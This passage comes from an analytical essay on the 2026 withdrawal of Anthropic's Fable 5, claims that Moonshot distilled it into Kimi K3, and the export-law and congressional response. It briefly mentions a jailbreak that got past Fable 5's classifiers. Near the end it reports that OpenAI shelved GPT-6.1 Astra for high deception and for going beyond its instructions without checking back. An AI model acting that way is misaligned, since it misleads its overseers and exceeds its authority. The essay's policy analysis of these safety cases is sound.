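| Combining the specialists | Only through a specialist that had already learned from them |
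| Testing before release | Only for comparison |

Timing and quantity both rule out pre-training. K3's pre-training must have been finished, or nearly finished, by June. If it used 10 trillion tokens, a plausible figure for a large model, the 2.56 billion tokens in the cautious estimate for a big campaign would have been about one part in 4,000 of the total.

Fine-tuning on that much text would have been quick. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use, so a single pass comes to

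6 × (1.04 × 10¹¹) × (2.56 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10²¹ operations.

An Nvidia H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion operations a second. If training reached 40% of that speed, 1,000 such chips would finish it in a little over an hour. Adding 30,000 tokens of input to each of the 640,000 exchanges would raise the time to about ten hours.

The reinforcement learning that follows fine-tuning takes longer. Lambert concludes from the timeline that Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3 as a teacher, though it might help later models. He doesn't mention the June days, but they weaken his argument less than they weaken Hancock's. If Moonshot had repeated the fine-tuning in mid-June, it would have had less than five weeks to retrain nine specialists, combine them and test the result. Few companies would risk that with a nearly finished model.

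A working version of K3 probably existed well before then. According to the launch post, an early version did most of the team's *kernel* optimisation (speeding up the code that runs on graphics chips) in the late stages of development. Moonshot didn't say when this happened, but a model that can do such work has already had a lot of training.

Moonshot could have taken a less demanding route by giving one specialist, probably a coding one, some extra training on Fable 5's traces, continuing its reinforcement learning for a couple of weeks, and then combining it with the other eight. The combining step can be fairly short, as it was in Ma and colleagues' experiment with a much smaller model. Thirty-four days might be enough for this, but 15 would be very tight. There is no public evidence that Moonshot did it.

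Any Fable 5 traces would also have needed work before Moonshot could train K3 on them. Moonshot trained K3 on sessions that kept the model's earlier reasoning, and it warns that K3's answers can become unstable if that reasoning is missing or if a user switches to K3 halfway through another model's session. Fable 5 never returned its raw reasoning, so Moonshot would have had to add reasoning from another model, as Glint seems to have done, or use the traces in some other way. Lambert thinks that distillers normally manage to extract the reasoning itself, and that answers without it are very hard to train on.

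The timing argument leaves open only a small, late role for Fable 5. Accounts that start on 1 July wrongly make even that role look impossible.

### Signs in the model itself

Users reported that K3 sometimes called itself Claude. This may well mean that its training data included Claude's answers, but earlier Kimi models also called themselves Claude. Months before Fable 5 came out, a Hugging Face user started a discussion of Kimi K2.5 titled "hi, who are you? -> I am Claude".

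A sign like this is useful only if it would be less likely without Fable 5. In terms of odds,

odds after = odds before × P(sign if Moonshot used Fable 5) / P(sign if it didn't).

Suppose a Kimi model trained on older Claude answers has an 80% chance of sometimes calling itself Claude, and adding Fable 5's answers raises this to 85%. The likelihood ratio is then 1.06, so someone who thought it 50% likely that K3 was trained on Fable 5's answers should move only to 51.5% after learning that K3 sometimes calls itself Claude. A resemblance between K3's writing style and Claude's is also weak evidence of training on Fable 5, because the Claude models write like one another. The resemblance could also come from the open web, which by 2026 contained a lot of text written by Claude.

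Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed that Chinese models contained "watermarks". If he meant Anthropic's text watermark, he was mistaken about K3, because Anthropic introduced it only after Moonshot had published K3's weights. He may have used the word loosely to mean telltale phrases, such as a model calling itself Claude. In that case, his claim adds nothing to the reports from users.

K3's weakness in cybersecurity is a more interesting clue. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that joint tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart found K3's cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models. Moonshot's own tests, summarised in arxiviq's *Kimi K3*, found that K3 could discover unknown software flaws but failed to produce a working attack in 75% of one set of hard cases. A model that learned programming from Fable 5 might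 well end up good at code and poor at attacks, because Fable 5's classifiers blocked this kind of work. But so might a model whose developer hadn't trained it much in cybersecurity. A company that wanted such answers could also have turned to an older model, as Zhipu did.

Because K3's weights are public, there is a more direct test. Take the answers that Fable 5 gave to accounts that Anthropic suspects belonged to Moonshot, and have Fable 5 answer the same questions again now. K3 can't have trained on the new answers. Then have K3 process both sets and calculate

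difference = average of ln *q* over the suspected answers − average of ln *q* over the new answers,

where *q* is the probability that K3 gives to each token. If K3 never saw the suspected answers, the difference should be close to zero. If the averages were −0.60 and −0.75, K3 would be giving a typical token in the suspected answers about 16% more probability, since e^0.15 = 1.16. Over thousands of answers, chance could hardly produce that. A result near zero wouldn't clear Moonshot, because later reinforcement learning can wear away the traces of a short fine-tuning.

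Anthropic may no longer have the text, because its 30-day limit on keeping the June records ran out four days before K3's release. It would still have the text only if it had made an exception and kept the records of suspicious accounts. The sessions that hobbyists posted on Hugging Face wouldn't be an adequate substitute, because a positive result from them might only mean that Moonshot had downloaded a public dataset.

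A test of that kind, or logs linking particular accounts to Moonshot, would make the accusation much stronger. So far, the only public support for it is officials' statements.

### Other ways to explain K3

By Anthropic's account, Moonshot had been collecting answers from older Claude models since long before June, so it had plenty of time to use them at every stage after pre-training. Those answers explain the Claude-like behaviour at least as well as Fable 5's do, without the timing problem. In that case, Kratsios would have been right that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers but wrong about which Claude model they came from.

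K3's size and design explain more of its strength. Its predecessor, Kimi K2, had 1.04 trillion parameters and used 32.6 billion for each token. K3 has nearly three times as many in total and uses more than three times as many for each token. Moonshot reports that changes to the design and training also made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, measured by improvement for a given amount of computing.

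Some of these changes are older than Fable 5, so they could not have come from its answers in June. Most language models keep a record of every earlier token and consult all of it at each step, which takes a lot of computation in long sessions. In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 instead uses Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a summary of fixed size. Moonshot introduced this method in October 2025 with an experimental model, Kimi Linear. Another of the older changes lets each layer draw selectively on the results of earlier layers. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with this feature matched an ordinary one with 20% less training computation.

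Moonshot also used reinforcement learning extensively. During training and testing, it created 51.2 million *sandboxes*, temporary virtual computers in which a model can safely test its work. The nine specialist models used to train the final model were Moonshot's own.

The technical report can't settle the matter, however, because Moonshot published K3's weights and much of the code but not the training data. NVIDIA, which also hosts the model, says Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it used or how it collected and labelled that text. All nine specialists started from the fine-tuned model, and the fine-tuning examples could have included any number of Claude's answers.

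K3's scores don't look like those of a model that got most of its ability from Fable 5. It scored 53% on AutomationBench-AA, a test of automated office workflows, the highest of any model, and developers preferred its web pages to Fable 5's. A distilled model can surpass the model it learned from through reinforcement learning, but the extra ability then comes from the reinforcement learning. K3 was weaker on advanced science. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, it scored 56.0% even with tools, compared with 63.0% for Fable 5. On CritPt, the physics benchmark where Lambert had said distillation should help most, it scored 23.4%, compared with 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot may not have tried to collect physics solutions, so the CritPt score is only mild evidence against a large effect from distillation.

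Lambert also made a more general objection on a podcast that SiliconANGLE quoted. He argued that if training on a better model's answers were enough, other developers could easily catch up with K3 or Zhipu's GLM-5.2 by training on their output. He doesn't expect anyone to do that through fine-tuning alone. This is a good reason to doubt that distillation accounts for most of K3's ability, though it could still have contributed modestly.

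Three days after K3's launch, another Chinese company, Alibaba, previewed a similar model, a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen, and claimed that only Fable 5 was better. This suggests that size accounts for much of both models' performance. But Qwen isn't independent evidence, because Anthropic accuses Alibaba of distilling Claude as well, and Alibaba is one of Moonshot's investors.

Kratsios's claim about the GB300 chips also matters here, because the stronger it is, the less one can infer about Fable 5 from K3's quality. If Moonshot did use some of Nvidia's best hardware, that would help explain how it could train such a large model and leave less for distillation to explain. The accusations about chips and distillation can both be true.

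K3's abilities most likely came mainly from its size and Moonshot's own training, with some help from older Claude models. Fable 5 may have contributed a little near the end, but the public evidence doesn't establish even that small contribution, let alone support Helberg's description.

### What the government threatened

In the week of the accusation, Bessent wrote on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation. American companies need a licence to supply foreign organisations on the Entity List. According to Axios, the administration had already considered adding Chinese AI labs to the list, which would in effect cut off American access to them.

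Sanctions could hurt Moonshot but would not affect K3's weights, which people could soon download from many places. The Next Web expected sanctions mainly to keep American money away while the company was trying to raise funds at a valuation of up to $50 billion. If Moonshot did use Fable 5's answers, sanctions would have punished it for that, but K3 would still have had any ability it gained from those answers.

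OpenAI was more cautious than the government. Its co-founder Greg Brockman said in the same week that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT models. When asked whether distillation was a technical or a policy problem, he called it "definitely a technical issue."

The timing argument is weak for later Kimi models. A company that began collecting Fable 5's answers on 1 July could have collected them for several months before its next round of fine-tuning, and any answers it had saved in June would have been a small part of the total.

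## Whether a short release defeats a later restriction

When Anthropic switched Fable 5 off, users kept whatever they had saved. That suggests an argument that the restriction came too late to matter:

1. A model's answers carry the part of its capability that matters.
2. Outsiders collected enough answers before the withdrawal.
3. Nobody can recall those answers.
4. So restricting the model afterwards achieves little.

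Answers that people saved while the model was public cannot be taken back. The subject and who was collecting determine whether those answers contain the important information and whether there are enough of them. Whether they defeat a later restriction also depends on its purpose. A government might want to stop people misusing the model, slow down rival developers, or give the developer time to repair its safeguards, and saved answers undermine these aims to very different degrees.

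### What the answers carried

Someone who wanted a particular program got the whole program in the answer. An attacker usually needs to know the flaws in a specific system, and saved answers cover that system only if somebody asked about it before the restriction. A rival developer wants text that will improve its own model, and Fable 5's text was less useful for this because it didn't include the full reasoning.

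The argument is weakest for the subjects that worried officials most. People could freely save answers about web design, but because of the classifiers, anyone collecting answers on cybersecurity or biology would have received mostly refusals and answers from a weaker model. Training a student model on harmless answers can still improve its ability in a blocked subject, so the classifiers reduced the leak in those subjects but did not eliminate it.

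Anyone who knew Amazon's jailbreak could have used it to get some security answers from Fable 5, but the technique stayed in a private report until after the withdrawal. In Anthropic's tests, other public models gave the same answers. If officials are right that there was a more serious workaround, an attacker could also have found it and kept the results, though there is no public evidence that anyone did.

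### Was three days long enough?

The campaign in Anthropic's letter about Alibaba lasted 45 days. At the same steady rate, three days would yield one fifteenth as many answers. That sounds like a small fraction, but a student model usually learns less from each extra example than from the one before. A simple way to describe this is

error = *k* × *n*^(−*a*),

where *n* is the number of examples, *k* is a constant and *a* sets how quickly the error falls. The constant cancels out when we compare the two collections:

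error after 3 days / error after 45 days = 15^*a*.

If *a* is 0.1, this is 1.31, so the student trained on the smaller collection makes about 31% more errors. The answer changes a lot with the exponent:

| Exponent *a* | Extra error from 3 days instead of 45 | Error after 3 days, if 45 days leave 20% | Examples needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15% | 22.9% | About a million times as many |
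| 0.1 | 31% | 26.2% | About 1,000 times as many |
| 0.2 | 72% | 34.4% | 32 times as many |
| 0.3 | 125% | 45.1% | 10 times as many |
| 0.5 | 287% | 77.5% | 4 times as many |

These exponents are assumptions, and nobody has published one for Fable 5's answers. As a rough check, in one of the mathematics experiments described earlier, increasing the number of examples from 10,000 to 50,000 cut a small student model's error from 71.9% to 64.9%. That implies an exponent of about 0.06. The exponent may be quite different for long programming tasks.

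The formula leaves out several things. Some errors may remain however much data the student gets. If these make up half of the 20% error in the table, an exponent of 0.1 gives 23.1% after three days, not 26.2%. The formula also assumes that the collector starts immediately. Someone who switched to the new model a day late would have two days of answers instead of 44, which raises the increase in errors from 31% to 36%. A longer campaign also lets the collector train a student, see what it gets wrong and ask about that, while three days hardly leaves time for one such round.

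With a low exponent, three days of answers are worth nearly as much as six weeks of them, which seems to support the argument that the restriction came too late. A low exponent also makes extra answers less valuable to anyone who already has many. The operation in the Alibaba letter had 28.8 million exchanges with older Claude models. Suppose it had added 1.92 million from Fable 5, the most it could have collected in three days at its average rate, and that each was as useful for training its student model as an exchange with an older Claude model. With an exponent of 0.1, the student's error would have fallen by less than 1%.

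The three days matter mainly if Fable 5's answers were better than the ones rivals already had, or solved problems that other available models couldn't. A few thousand answers to those problems might be enough, and a well-prepared company could have collected them, although no large campaign is publicly known.

### Beyond recall, but not available to everyone

Each user saved a different small part of what Fable 5 wrote, so saved answers don't spread the way leaked weights do. The best-known public collection comes from 60 sessions.

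Saved answers also go out of date as training material. A developer training a student model next year will be able to choose newer teacher models, so the answers from June will be worth collecting only where those models are no better.

### Stopping misuse

Withdrawing the model was most effective against misuse. Within hours of the order, it had stopped all new requests, including those from people who had found a way around the safeguards and told nobody.

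R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because enforcement depends on tracking inventories of goods. The argument applies well to saved text, which nobody can track, but poorly to access to a hosted model. Every request to a hosted model has to pass through servers that Anthropic or a cloud company controls, so those servers are an effective chokepoint.

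After 12 June, people had only the dangerous material they had already saved, and the classifiers had stopped the model from producing most such material. Saved attack code that worked against an unpatched flaw would be a serious exception, but further requests for such code would have failed.

The amount of misuse the withdrawal prevented is harder to estimate. If Anthropic is right about the other public models, the withdrawal did little to hinder attackers, because those models stayed online, but people defending their own software lost their best tool.

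### Slowing rival developers

Saved answers undermine this aim the most, and they undermine a short restriction more than a long one. Fable 5 was unavailable for just under 19 days. A company that had collected answers in June might have spent all of that time filtering them and training on them, then collected more on 1 July without any delay to its work. If the ban had lasted a year or two, the same collection would have been a one-off gain.

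The value of a delay also depends on how soon rivals would have caught up on their own. In CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican sponsoring a bill on distillation, estimates the American lead at six to 12 months, but he offers no measurement to support the figure.

Kimi K3 suggests a shorter lag, at least for general ability. Moonshot published its weights about seven weeks after Fable 5 first went on sale. The actual lag is longer than seven weeks, because K3 hadn't quite caught up and Anthropic must have had Fable 5 working for some time before it launched. The lag is longer still in cybersecurity, where K3 was much weaker than other frontier models. A reasonable guess is that open-weight models trail by a couple of months to a year, depending on the subject.

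Nineteen days are about 10% of a six-month lead and 5% of a 12-month one. Even that overstates the effect, because rivals don't stop work when they lose access to one American model. Roughly,

delay = *w* × *R*,

where *R* is the length of the restriction and *w* is the share of a rival's progress that depends on fresh answers from the restricted model. If *w* is a fifth, which is only a guess, 19 days of restriction delay the rival by about four days. Saved answers and other teachers lower *w* further.

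Harrigan would presumably put *w* much higher. He thinks countries like China may be choosing to stay six to 12 months behind and copy American models for 5 to 10% of the cost, until the American market falters and they can overtake it. If so, permanently cutting off access would hurt them badly. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic made a similar argument in July, when it urged tighter export controls and said Chinese rivals were closing the gap quickly through distillation. But Anthropic would gain from those controls, and a model as large and original as K3 doesn't look like the work of a company that is holding back to copy others.

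David Sacks drew the opposite lesson from K3. In Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, he warned that America was "tying itself in knots" with plans for federal agencies to approve models before release, and that other countries wouldn't follow its rules. He is right that American regulators can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. But K3 is weak evidence that restrictions on Fable 5 helped Moonshot, because Moonshot must have done nearly all the work on K3 before June.

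### Gaining time for repairs

George Whitesides, the Democratic co-sponsor of Harrigan's bill, told CyberScoop that every month without theft is "a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs". Gaining that time does not require keeping the model's answers secret. Nothing users saved in June made it harder for Anthropic to build a better classifier. The old answers did not help users get past the new classifier either, although saved refusals might show roughly which requests the old classifiers blocked.

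Of its aims, the June restriction most clearly achieved this one. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards against the reported technique. The drawback of the safeguards for users was that Fable 5 now handed some routine coding and debugging to Opus 4.8, according to RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026).

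Anthropic could also have built the classifier with Fable 5 still online, so the withdrawal's only benefit was the misuse it prevented in the meantime. The size of that benefit depends on how serious the jailbreak was, which is disputed. The order's terms may also have slowed the work. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the model could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix it.

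### How export law reached the model

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the export rules, used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly about chips and chipmaking equipment for China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

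An export normally means sending something out of the country, but BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* also counts releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's own country. Lawyers call this a *deemed export*. The order could therefore reach foreign nationals in San Francisco, including Anthropic's staff.

It is doubtful that an answer from Fable 5 counts as a release of Fable 5. According to CustomsMobile's *§ 734.15*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives technology or source code in a spoken or written exchange. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user doesn't see the model's weights, architecture, or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

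Harvard Law Review uses a comparison with ordinary software to counter a reply the government could make, that distillation makes access as good as a release. The deemed-export rule excludes *object code*, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a model's answer a release. The argument is stronger for Fable 5, because distillation doesn't recover the teacher's weights.

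Rozenshtein suggested another legal basis for the controls. The export rules define "technology" as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and some answers might qualify, such as instructions for a controlled cyberattack tool. This fits the government's worry better, but it would justify controls on particular answers, not on a model used mostly for spreadsheets and web pages. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter named the two models but no category of answers. A company called Legion Legaltech sued to challenge the directive on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

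The same rules would give the government little help in recovering what users had saved. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology and software fall outside the export rules once somebody has made them available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. Posting them on a public website counts, and so does selling them by subscription to anyone. There are exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use to make a gun. The Fable 5 sessions on Hugging Face are therefore probably outside the rules. Many private collections may be too, because BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes information that isn't "technology", and a saved horror game is unlikely to count as technology.

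According to the Harvard Law Review, this exception might have covered Fable 5 itself, since anyone could subscribe. That argument seems less secure, because Anthropic sold the model's answers to the public but never published the model.

### Distillation and the bills in Congress

Kevin Wolf, who used to run export administration at the Commerce Department, said of the present position, "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model". Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, concluded that export controls can do nothing about the kind of distillation Anthropic alleged. Laws against computer fraud and trade secret theft are probably not enough either, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026).

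The House passed the remote access bill mentioned earlier, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee. The bill would let BIS require a licence when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network. That power would have given the June order a much stronger legal basis. But the power applies to requests, so it would not have affected answers already saved.

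The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act deals with distillation directly. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 after a session on 22 April. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains how the bill would work. The government would have 180 days to identify foreign organisations that had extracted capabilities from American models, along with the networks that supplied them with fake accounts. It would publish a list of the attackers, and officials would vote on whether to add each one to the Entity List. The president could also choose to freeze their property, which leaves room to bargain.

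All of that would take longer than a three-day release. If the bill had become law on the day of the committee's session, the first assessment would have been due on 19 October, more than four months after Fable 5's withdrawal. The bill could still have had some effect in June if the prospect of sanctions had deterred companies from collecting. The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill in general but thinks its definition of extraction is too broad because it relies heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service.

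The Model Theft Act might pass as part of the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the House and a Senate committee had each approved a version of the defence bill by mid-October. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the Model Theft Act on 15 November.

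Other proposals are milder. Harrigan and Whitesides' AI Cyber Defense Act, announced in October, would have the government's standards institute define what counts as a distillation attack and then write voluntary guidance on preventing them. A bill described in Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill* would let AI companies share more information about attacks. Companies are cautious about this now because they are unsure how competition law applies. In a short release, sharing could let one company warn another about a network of fake accounts on the first morning. By contrast, a House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

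None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. The executive branch had talked more than it had acted. In an April memo, the White House promised to share information with AI companies and to "explore" ways of holding foreign distillers accountable. Uren cites a Reuters report that the government had planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List in June, but held off to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. Despite Bessent's threats in July, no Chinese developer had been put on the list over distillation by mid-October, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

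Anthropic has meanwhile made its models harder to copy. In October it stopped users from editing conversation history, which Zhou describes as a way to limit the extraction of reasoning.

### Stopping a model earlier

A developer that stops a model before release avoids the problem of saved answers. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. The public had no answers from the model to save, and no customer had built anything that depended on it.

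A limited release is a compromise. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington asked OpenAI in June to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. Vetted partners can save answers like anyone else, and a large company could save a great many. But the developer knows who they are, has contracts with them and can notice if one starts sending millions of odd requests. If there are only a hundred accounts, nobody can hide their requests by spreading them across 25,000 fake ones. The report of an unauthorised group using Mythos Preview suggests that this protection is imperfect. It also tends not to last, because developers want to sell their models. By mid-July, a version called GPT-5.6 Sol was already in the public blind tests that K3 won.

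| | Stopped before release | Limited release | Withdrawn after public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-5.6 | Fable 5 |
| Who can save answers | Nobody in the public | Vetted partners | Anyone with an account |
| Can the developer trace them? | Doesn't arise | Usually | Only with difficulty |
| Who loses a tool they rely on | Nobody | A few partners, if it ends | Every customer |
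| Who can find faults first | The developer and its testers | The partners too | Everybody |

The last row gives the main argument for a public release. Amazon reported its jailbreak two days after the launch, even though outsiders had tested Fable 5 beforehand. A longer private test might have revealed it, but some faults will probably always appear only when very many people use a model.

A presidential order in June set up a voluntary arrangement that lets developers give officials access to a model up to 30 days before release and agree with them on which trusted partners get it first. The order came too late to give officials 30 days with Fable 5. According to S&P Global's account of the hearing, Kessler, the export official, told the House committee that developers who ignore the arrangement now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Ami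 Bera, a Democrat on the committee, doubted that the government could compel a developer to come forward.

Anthropic wants the government to have stronger powers. Days before the June order, Dario Amodei argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model that outside testers find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Sacks objects that approvals cause delays that China won't face. A 30-day review does take longer than the 19 days Fable 5 was offline. But during the review, the developer can repair the model before anyone depends on it, and rivals can't save any of its answers.
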